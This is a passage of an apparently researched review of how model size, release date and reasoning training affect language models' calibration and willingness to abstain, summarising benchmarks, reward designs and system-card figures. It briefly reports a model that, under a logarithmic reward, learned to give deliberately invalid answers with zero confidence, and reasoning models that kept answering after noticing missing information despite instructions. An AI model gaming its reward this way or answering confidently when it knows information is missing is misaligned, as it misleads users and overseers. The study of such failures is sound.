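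The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues had tested questions on GPT-3 175B and kept the 437 that it did not consistently get right. On the other 380 questions, the average truth score (on a scale from 0 to 1) still fell from 0.378 at 350M to 0.258 at 6.7B, but then rose slightly to 0.284 at 175B.

Newer models soon stopped following this trend. An appendix to the paper reports multiple-choice results for models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. At the largest sizes, scores rose with size again, though slowly. A straight-line projection gave OpenAI's InstructGPT only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95% for people. DeepMind had filtered its model's training text more heavily, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers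 were always present. Without that training, the Anthropic model's scores fell with size, as in the older models, so at least in this case training had reversed the effect of size.

### Better calibrated, but biased against "none of the above"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used models without post-training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and compared the probability the models assigned to each letter with how often that letter was correct. In almost all cases, calibration improved with size.

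Kadavath and colleagues included the TruthfulQA questions and found no decline with size. They listed all the options before the model chose, whereas Lin and colleagues had calculated the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The two studies also used different models, but Kadavath and colleagues tie their result specifically to listing the options.

They also tested in two experiments whether models could judge their own answers. In one, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the other, they trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would be right. When trained only on trivia, the 52B model separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia, but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training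 raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853. Larger models generally did better in both experiments, so they gave a system better information for deciding when to abstain.

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", the closest the models could come to abstaining. Both accuracy and calibration fell. The largest model, with 52B parameters, was well calibrated when choosing among specific answers, but even it chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help.

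The Brier score for self-evaluation could also make weak models look better than they were. On programming problems, it did not improve with model size. The smallest models almost always wrote faulty code, so they could score well by rating all of it as probably wrong.

Later work supports the finding on calibration, with exceptions. Tao and colleagues found that the larger models in their sample of 80 were better calibrated. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models on 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. For each fact, they compared the probabilities a model gave to a true statement and several false ones, and treated the highest as the model's confidence. They then calculated a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each group.

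| Model family | Smallest and largest size | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M, 6.7B | 0.299, 0.154 |
| First Gemma | 2B, 7B | 0.113, 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 12B | 0.395, 0.193 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 8B | 0.170, 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 9B | 0.247, 0.114 |

Calibration error fell with size in all five families. But Kissling and colleagues also calculated confidence in other ways, including from how much a model's answers varied across five wordings of the same fact. With that method, error rose with size in every family, from 0.128 to 0.436 in Gemma 3, which contradicts their statement that larger size helped with all their methods. They also found that calibration error tended to be lower where accuracy was higher, and they suspect that most of the gain in calibration came from models knowing more.

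### Fewer questions avoided

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) covers 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Their disclosed sizes range from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing information, using 15 wordings of the prompt for each, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

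Models with post-training gave more correct answers than models without it, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave more incorrect answers overall. A model that knows more should avoid fewer questions, so the increase in errors matters more than the drop in avoidance.

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Share of answers given that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
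| Earlier model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Later model | 50 | 5 | 45 | 47% |

The later model is more likely to be right when it answers, but it gives 45 wrong answers instead of 30, so someone who believes every answer will be misled more often. Zhou and colleagues also had people check model outputs and found that they often missed the errors on difficult questions.

The paper's "avoidant" category is much broader than abstention, because it includes refusals on ethical grounds and text that isn't an answer. For example, a model without post-training might continue a sum with something unrelated, and that would count as avoidance. As in TruthfulQA, some early models therefore got credit for failing to produce an answer.

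The title names both size and instruction training as causes, but comparing the models partly separates their effects. Six sizes of BLOOM and three of LLaMA 2 come both with and without post-training. The GPT series also includes several versions of a 175B model with different post-training. On the paper's summary measures, models with and without post-training form different clusters. Among those with post-training, the most powerful model in each family was correct most often but did no better than the others at keeping errors down. For avoidance, these measures support the claim about post-training more clearly than the claim about size. Zhou and colleagues suggest that post-training reduced avoidance because developers had set out to build models that were "never evasive".

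Summaries can overstate the result. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya summarised it for Science Media Centre Spain as larger models becoming less reliable on simpler questions. But the paper reports that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave dozens of anecdotal examples in an online supplement from models too new for the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These models still attempted tasks beyond their ability. The problem had therefore not gone away by late 2024, but the examples weren't a systematic sample, so they can't show whether it had become rarer.

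### Larger models in the same generation

More recently, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Each model took the test three times, and for each question it had to choose one of four answers and state the probability that its answer was right.

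The larger model in each generation reportedly had the lower Brier score. The developers do not disclose these models' sizes, so "larger" here means higher in a developer's product range.

| Larger and smaller model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.124, 0.169 |
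| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini | 0.117, 0.131 | 0.067, 0.091 |

The GPT-5 result in the table is for standard reasoning effort. At low effort, GPT-5 scored 0.141, worse than Mini and the even smaller Nano (0.133).

ECE tells a less tidy story. By that measure, Opus 4.5 was clearly worse than Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly worse than Flash. The two measures can disagree because the Brier score also rewards a model for getting more answers right. A model with accuracy a that gave the same confidence, a, to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score would be

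a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a).

GPT-5 was right 76.6% of the time, which gives 0.179 by this formula, and it scored 0.117. Nano was right 70.5% of the time, which gives 0.208, and it scored 0.133. So Nano's score was better than the formula's value by 0.075, and GPT-5's by 0.062. That difference is small enough to be noise, but GPT-5's better Brier score came from getting more answers right and is not evidence that it judged its own answers better than Nano did.

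Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst model in the study by a wide margin. It scored 0.367, where lower is better, about twice the 0.1875 that random guessing with a constant 25% confidence would score on average. It nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%, and its high figures bore little relation to its accuracy. It was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions, but on the unknowable ones its average confidence was slightly below its accuracy. Its poor overall score therefore doesn't mean that it mistook unknowable questions for ones it could answer.

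The test did not measure abstention directly because every question called for a choice. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions. Most refusals in the study came on the word questions, usually because a model would not reproduce copyrighted text, so it would be a mistake to count them as admissions of ignorance.

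### Separating size from release date

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use Flash-Lite to show that newer models are not always better calibrated. It did score worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash-Lite is also a lighter product than Flash, so both the generation and the position in the range changed. Where the study compares successive models at the same level of a range, the newer one had the lower Brier score every time. That was true of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro.

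Two generations of Claude show how easily size and date can be confused.

| Brier score | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.149 |
| Version 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.103 |

Moving from Sonnet to Opus lowered the score by 0.034 in version 4.5 and 0.042 in version 4.6. Moving from version 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 0.038 for Sonnet and 0.046 for Opus. Someone who compared only Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.6 would find an improvement of 0.080 and might attribute all of it to size, although about half came with the new release. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same, with Sonnet, the smaller model, slightly ahead.

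Newer models differ from older ones in several ways at once, including training text, post-training and sometimes architecture, and these changes may not all help. Kissling and colleagues found Gemma 3 worse calibrated than the first Gemma models. The largest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 12 billion parameters, had a calibration error of 0.193, compared with 0.077 for the largest first-generation model, which has 7 billion. Gemma 3 12B was also less accurate on factual questions, at 53.9% compared with 62.4%.

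This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model generation either, because the Gemma 3 models were instruction-tuned and the first Gemma models are not marked as such. The gap also depended on how Kissling and colleagues measured confidence. When they averaged it over five wordings of each fact, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 7B had almost identical Brier scores (0.084 and 0.083). Gemma 3 looks worse when confidence is measured from a single wording, but the cause could be its tuning, its weaker knowledge of these facts or its greater sensitivity to phrasing.

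Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, held size fixed by comparing three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases, but on a very different task. They gave a model one person's answers to a psychological questionnaire and asked it to complete another questionnaire as that person. They then correlated people's real scores on the first questionnaire with the model's simulated scores on the second, and compared this correlation with the one between people's real scores on both. They call the agreement between the two correlations "calibration", but it is unrelated to a model's confidence in being right.

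| Release | Match with human correlations (r) | Same direction as in people | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.679 | 13 of 14 pairs | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.696 | 13 of 14 pairs | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.649 | 10 of 14 pairs | 0.403 |

The Llama results improved slightly and then got worse, but the panel contained only 14 pairs of questionnaires, and Lee and Wang call the ranking indicative only. A Qwen model they also tested got the direction right in 82.7% of pairs on a panel of 139 but only 71.4% on this one, so the choice of panel alone can change a score by 11 points. On AbstentionBench, which does measure abstention, the 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 had almost the same average recall. The questionnaire results are a reason to retest after an update, but not evidence that newer models have become worse at recognising their limits.

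### The claim that survives

The main studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compared different things and treated non-answers differently.

| Study | What differed between the models | What the researchers measured | Treatment of a non-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Size within each family | Truth of answers about misconceptions | Counted as true |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Size within one series | Fit between probabilities and accuracy | Not offered in the main test |
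| Zhou and colleagues | Size, date and post-training | Correct, avoidant and incorrect responses | Counted as avoidant |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Product level and release | Stated confidence and accuracy | Scored as a random guess |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Size, date and training | Abstention on questions that call for it | Counted as a success if called for |

A single larger model could fit every row. It could give fewer empty replies than its smaller relative and assign better probabilities to its answers, yet make more errors in total because it attempts nearly every question. It could also fail to identify questions that have no answer.

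Results on TruthfulQA conflict directly. Larger models did worse in 2021, but the largest did better soon afterwards. Lin and colleagues had expected something like this, because they thought that size alone would not stop models from imitating human falsehoods and that fine-tuning was more promising. "Larger models are less truthful" fairly describes the early models they tested, under their prompt and scoring, but it stopped being a good generalization once developers changed the training.

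Only a claim about calibration on questions that have answers still holds. Among models of the same generation with similar training, the larger one's confidence usually matches its accuracy better. This has been true from Anthropic's 2022 models to several open and commercial families in 2026, though some of the advantage is only greater knowledge, and the direction can reverse with a different measure of calibration or confidence.

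These findings don't establish that larger models are better at declining to answer. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was biased against "none of the above", and the effect of size on abstention recall depended on post-training, even when Meta and the Allen Institute post-trained the same Llama weights. Release date is an even weaker guide than size. The Claude models improved with each version, but a new version can differ from the old one in any part of its training, including whether it rewards or discourages "I don't know".

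## Does training models to reason still weaken abstention?

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length before they answer. In AbstentionBench, two such models abstained much less often than the models they were made from. Newer open models show a similar drop in abstention. But researchers have reversed the drop by changing the training problems or rewards, and OpenAI has released a small reasoning model that abstains on about half the questions in a test of factual knowledge.

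### What a guess is worth

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards encourages guessing, because a correct final answer typically earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a problem. Its expected reward from guessing is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2,

while abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still pay if the chance were one in a thousand. If a wrong answer costs one point, the expected reward from guessing becomes

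0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6,

and abstaining is better, as it is whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, turns such rewards into changes in behaviour. The model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose ten attempts at a hard problem produce two correct answers, six wrong ones and two abstentions.

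| Response | Advantage with no penalty for errors | Advantage with a penalty of one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Abstention | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.75 |

Without a penalty, training discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. If none of the ten attempts is correct, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, although abstaining would have been the best response. With the penalty, training encourages abstention on this problem. On an easier problem with six correct answers, two wrong answers and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining would be −0.5, so training would discourage it.

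*TruthRL* (2025) compares the two schemes in practice. Rewarding only correct answers soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, while the scheme with a penalty preserved it. Even with the penalty, abstention became rarer during training in groups that also contained a correct answer, so the model was not learning to abstain on everything.

This argument explains why a model would guess when an answer exists, but it applies less directly to questions that have no answer, such as the one about a sliding ladder of unknown length. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining is never right during training, and the habit of answering may carry over to questions that can't be answered. The two reasoning models in AbstentionBench were trained to imitate worked solutions, so the reward could have affected them only through the models that wrote those solutions.

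### The same models with and without reasoning training

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. It compared six of these models (two sizes of Qwen3 and one model each from the OLMo, Falcon, Phi and Llama families) with instruction-tuned versions that had no reasoning training. The Falcon model, Falcon-H1, is a hybrid state-space model, so the study tests abstention in that architecture, but not against a matched standard transformer.

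Tsvilodub and colleagues took 500 test questions each from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. The unanswerable questions in QuestBench are grade-school math problems with one necessary value removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it noticed this. A model that went on to answer an unanswerable question therefore failed to follow an explicit instruction.

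All the reasoning models did better at answering than at abstaining. The instruction-tuned versions did better at abstaining overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The gap between answering and abstaining was larger in the reasoning versions by 1.67 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 1.54 to 1.80), or a factor of about 5.3 in the odds. For example, suppose an instruction-tuned model succeeds on 80% of both answerable and unanswerable questions (odds of 4 to 1). If its reasoning version also answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly, this difference means it abstains on only about 43% of the unanswerable ones.

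The gap would also widen if reasoning training improved a model's answers and left its abstention unchanged, so the figure of 1.67 doesn't measure lost abstention alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues do report that abstention itself was worse in the reasoning models. They attribute the difference to reasoning training, but two versions of a model can differ in other parts of their post-training too.

They also recruited 126 people and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a pool of 24, decided whether each was answerable, and then typed either an answer or an explanation of what was missing. People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and every reasoning model abstained less accurately than the people did. The comparison is rough because the people had seen an example of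 each kind of question and only had to choose between two buttons, whereas the models wrote free responses to a much larger set of questions.

People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning was probably longer on the unanswerable questions, although Tsvilodub and colleagues put the probability of a real difference at only 85%. The models generally mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning afterwards. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* likewise reports that reasoning models can recognise the flaws in unanswerable problems but often fail to abstain. Much of the failure to abstain therefore seems to happen after a model has noticed the problem.

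The loss of abstention is smaller and less consistent in tests with images. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about indoor video, pairing 1,636 that a model should decline with 1,636 that it could answer. For example, a model should decline to say what lies on "the white cabinet" when the room has several white cabinets. Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text, comes in "instruct" and "thinking" versions at four sizes.

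| Qwen3-VL size | Abstention recall: instruct, thinking | Abstention precision: instruct, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6%, 25.6% | 66.6%, 74.8% |
| 4B | 27.9%, 27.1% | 80.7%, 81.7% |
| 8B | 33.9%, 27.0% | 82.0%, 83.7% |
| 32B | 31.3%, 21.7% | 87.5%, 91.7% |

Recall rose slightly in the smallest model and fell by almost ten points in the largest. Precision rose at every size, so the thinking versions were more often right when they abstained. The 32B figures imply that unnecessary abstentions fell from about 4.5% of the answerable questions to 2.0%. The 32B thinking version therefore abstained less on both answerable and unanswerable questions. This looks more like a general shift towards answering than a loss of the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

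### More thinking from the same model

Many reasoning models let users set how long the model reasons before answering. Changing this setting does not test the effect of reasoning training, because the model's parameters stay the same.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave models an image of a scene and an instruction for a robot, and asked what the robot should do. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 6,069 instructions, each of which a careful robot should decline or query. They varied reasoning effort in GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table shows the model's abstention rates overall and for the three largest categories.

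| Reasoning effort | All instructions | Object not in the scene | Object or place not specified | Robot lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 12.7% | 17.7% | 25.6% |
| Low | 14.8% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 40.9% |
| Medium | 11.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 30.1% |
| High | 9.8% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 24.7% |

Abstentions fell by 267 between no reasoning and high reasoning effort. Requests for something that wasn't there, such as a rubber duck, and vague requests, such as "Move that over there", accounted for 260 of that drop. When the instruction required an ability the robot lacked, such as smelling an orange, a little reasoning raised abstention by 15 points, but more reasoning removed the gain. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model devise plausible plans and workarounds when it should recognise that no valid action exists.

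Yeke and colleagues' prompt may have discouraged abstention. They told the model to describe what it would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented", and did not mention declining. When they added an explicit policy on abstention, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 88.3% of a subset of 1,000 instructions, up from 15.4%. But the benchmark contains no instructions that a robot should simply carry out, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The result doesn't show how many sensible requests the model would have refused under that policy.

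Some of the labels are also debatable. If a table holds several wooden blocks and the user asks the model to move "the wooden block", choosing one may be acceptable. Models abstained least often on this kind of request, in 2.6% of cases across the six main models.

Other tests of reasoning effort give mixed results. Wu and colleagues found that thinking made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose recall was 44.1% without it and 43.1% with it. OpenAI's o1 showed no steady trend in AbstentionBench, and GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard effort than at low effort in Confidence Bench. GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so neither result establishes what happens in the strongest closed models of 2026. None of these tests can show the effect of reasoning training either, because a model with reasoning switched off has still had that training.

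### Putting unanswerable problems into training

If models stop abstaining because every training problem has an answer, adding unanswerable ones should help. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on mathematics problems. After standard reinforcement learning, their models mostly declined fewer than 10% of unanswerable questions, and sometimes only about 1%. When artificial unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable problems written by people, rose from 1% to 81%. Accuracy on answerable problems generally fell only modestly.

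Tsvilodub and colleagues made a larger change. About 60% of their training questions were unanswerable, and they counted an abstention on such a question as correct. They also designed a reward, which they call SURE, to discourage models from reasoning on after noticing that something is missing. A second language model reads the working and finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If that is sentence k of n, the wasted share of the working is e = (n − k)/n, and the reward is

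0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × e.

Suppose a model writes 40 sentences about an unanswerable problem and first mentions the missing value in the tenth. Then e is 0.75, and the model earns 0.625 for abstaining or 0.125 for guessing. If it had abstained after 12 sentences, it would have earned about 0.92. If the model never mentions missing information in its working, e is zero. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.5, and a correct response earns at least 0.5, so a model can't earn more by leaving out the missing information and guessing than by abstaining.

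They trained three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion with SURE. For comparison, they also trained them with a reward for correctness alone and with one for correctness minus a length penalty. All three rewards improved abstention. The averages below are for the 4B models on AbstentionBench questions.

| Training | Abstention recall: subjective or false premise | Abstention recall: other | Accuracy on answerable questions: subjective or false premise | Accuracy on answerable questions: other |
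|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| SURE | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The correctness-only reward raised abstention more than SURE did. SURE's advantages were that it preserved accuracy on answerable questions and shortened the models' reasoning, by 44% on average across all four models. Rewarding correctness alone was therefore enough to improve abstention, without also rewarding efficient reasoning, when the training set included unanswerable questions and abstaining on them counted as correct.

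These results may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere. Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, though no question appeared in both sets. They used the same Qwen3 model to judge responses during training and in the final test, so the trained models may have adapted to that judge. The prompt also always warned that information might be missing.

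Fine-tuned models can also learn to recognize unanswerable questions by their wording without learning what makes them unanswerable. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by supervised fine-tuning on their questions about video, which raised its abstention recall from 27% to 83%. Recall stayed at 83% when they replaced the images with random ones. A simple classifier that saw only the words in each question reached 85%. It could use words such as "who", which were more common in questions that should be declined. The same question may be answerable in one room and not in another, so a model that relies on such words will fail when the scene changes.

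Song and colleagues partly address this worry, because their models trained only on artificial problems and still improved on problems written by people. But a number deleted from a mathematics problem is a narrow kind of missing information. Their result is stronger evidence that standard training can be fixed for mathematics than that training on a small share of unanswerable problems makes models more cautious in general.

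### Rewarding honest confidence

Trainers can label the ladder question "unanswerable" once and use that label for every model. When a question has an answer, some models may get it right and others may not, so the reward has to depend on how likely the model is to be right. TruthRL does this with a penalty for wrong answers. Another approach has the model always answer and state its confidence, and rewards it for stating that confidence honestly.

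Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

A model with a 20% chance of being right that claims to be certain has an expected reward of −0.6, the same as under a penalty of one point. If it states 20%, its expected reward is

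0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) + 0.8 × (−0.2²) = 0.04.

Under RLCR, a model with probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating exactly p as its confidence, which earns p² on average. Since p² is above zero, a hedged guess still earns slightly more on average than a wrong answer given with zero confidence, which earns zero. RLCR therefore doesn't teach a model to abstain, but it gives the user or another program a figure for deciding whether to rely on the answer.

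Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one can teach a model to give wrong answers deliberately. Suppose the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A guess with a 20% chance of being right, honestly reported at 20% confidence, then has an expected reward of about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a toy task, Damani and colleagues' model trained with this reward almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration error and accuracy both fell to zero. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and calibration error was 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty avoids the problem because it never exceeds one point.

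A comparison at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, separates the effect of the reward from the effect of reasoning particularly well. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two reasoning models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on the same 30,000 mathematics problems with different rewards. Their method, also called CALIBER, asks the model for its confidence twice. The confidence it gives before working on a problem should match the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed, and the confidence it gives after answering should match whether that answer is right. The table shows how the copies of the 30B model did on science questions from GPQA, which was not used in training.

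| Training | Calibration error (ECE) | Ranking (AUROC) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.248 | 0.626 | 54.0% |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.400 | 0.503 | 59.9% |
| RLCR | 0.130 | 0.618 | 42.8% |
| CALIBER | 0.025 | 0.731 | 58.0% |

Rewarding only correctness made the model more accurate, but its confidence became much too high and almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. CALIBER achieved most of that accuracy gain and improved both measures of confidence. All four versions reason before they answer, so reasoning itself can't explain the difference. RLCR improved calibration on this test but lowered accuracy by 11 points, a loss that did not appear on the held-out mathematics problems.

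The benefits carried over only partly to obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 30B versions were right only 4% to 5% of the time. CALIBER's calibration error was 0.40, which is far lower than the correctness-only version's 0.94 but still very poor. Finlay and colleagues measured confidence, not abstention, so a system would still need a rule for when its confidence is too low to answer.

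### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* shows how much reasoning models from one developer can differ on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the table of results on his blog and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

| Model | Accuracy | Rate of hallucination reported by OpenAI |
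|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

Compared with o1, o3 got more questions right but hallucinated twice as often. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, and o3 to 8%. This is uncertain because the system card also describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures. All three are reasoning models, so these figures can't show the effect of reasoning training, but they show that hallucinations rose from one generation of reasoning models to the next.

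The next generation was very different. Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, using figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The newer model's accuracy was two points lower, but its error rate was 49 points lower. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so with that penalty it would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

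The two models belong to different generations, and OpenAI could have changed much more than the reward between them, so the figures don't prove that a new reward caused the improvement. They do show that a reasoning model need not attempt nearly every question. But they cover only questions that have answers, so they don't show how gpt-5-thinking-mini would respond to the ladder problem.

### Is reasoning to blame?

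The evidence suggests that whether reasoning training weakens abstention depends mainly on how developers do the training. Finlay and colleagues trained the same starting model with different rewards, and its calibration changed in opposite directions. Song and colleagues restored most of the missing abstention on a set of mathematics problems by changing a tenth of the training data. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, even a plain reward for correctness improved abstention, because abstaining could be the correct response.

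Reasoning may still reduce abstention somewhat on its own. With the same training, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained about four percentage points less overall at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent the missing detail, and past training may have taught it to do so. But this result comes from one small model, and the effect was much smaller than that of an explicit instruction, which raised abstention by more than 70 percentage points.

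It is reasonable to expect reasoning training to weaken abstention when a model is trained only on problems that have answers and gets no reward for admitting doubt. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, and methods for restoring abstention have been tested on even smaller ones. Knowing that a new closed model reasons is not enough to predict whether it will abstain, because its developer may have changed the training problems or the reward.

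## Do methods for reading a model's confidence work on the next generation?

When users cannot predict whether a new model will abstain, they can try to read its confidence and decide which answers to trust. Researchers have published many methods for this, but tested most of them on models that developers have since replaced. A method can stop being useful because it gives misleading results on newer models, because newer models do as well without it, or because providers no longer supply the output it needs, so a method that people have given up may still work.

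### The advice of 2023

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents evidence that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to options A to D with how often those options were right. Post-training left average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions about the same and greatly improved the score on TruthfulQA.

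How closely a model's probabilities matched its accuracy also changed a great deal between generations. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models with preference training could state their confidence more accurately than their own probabilities implied. Many commercial models did not return probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of responses that gave the most common answer. One of their prompts for stated confidence asked for four guesses and a probability for each. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of both methods.

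| Model | Trivia questions: sampled, stated | Science questions: sampled, stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.105 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in nine of the ten comparisons, but the size of the gain varied by model. On science questions, it cut calibration error by about 30% in Claude 1 and 73% in Claude 2, so a test of Claude 1 would have badly underestimated the method's value for Claude 2. In Llama 2, stated confidence was better calibrated but worse at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right.

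Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly on reasoning and professional knowledge. The models usually stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, but were right much less often than that. Methods that use a model's internal probabilities ranked answers somewhat better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison, though neither figure was far above chance. Comparing several answers to the same question also improved the ranking, but no method was consistently the best.

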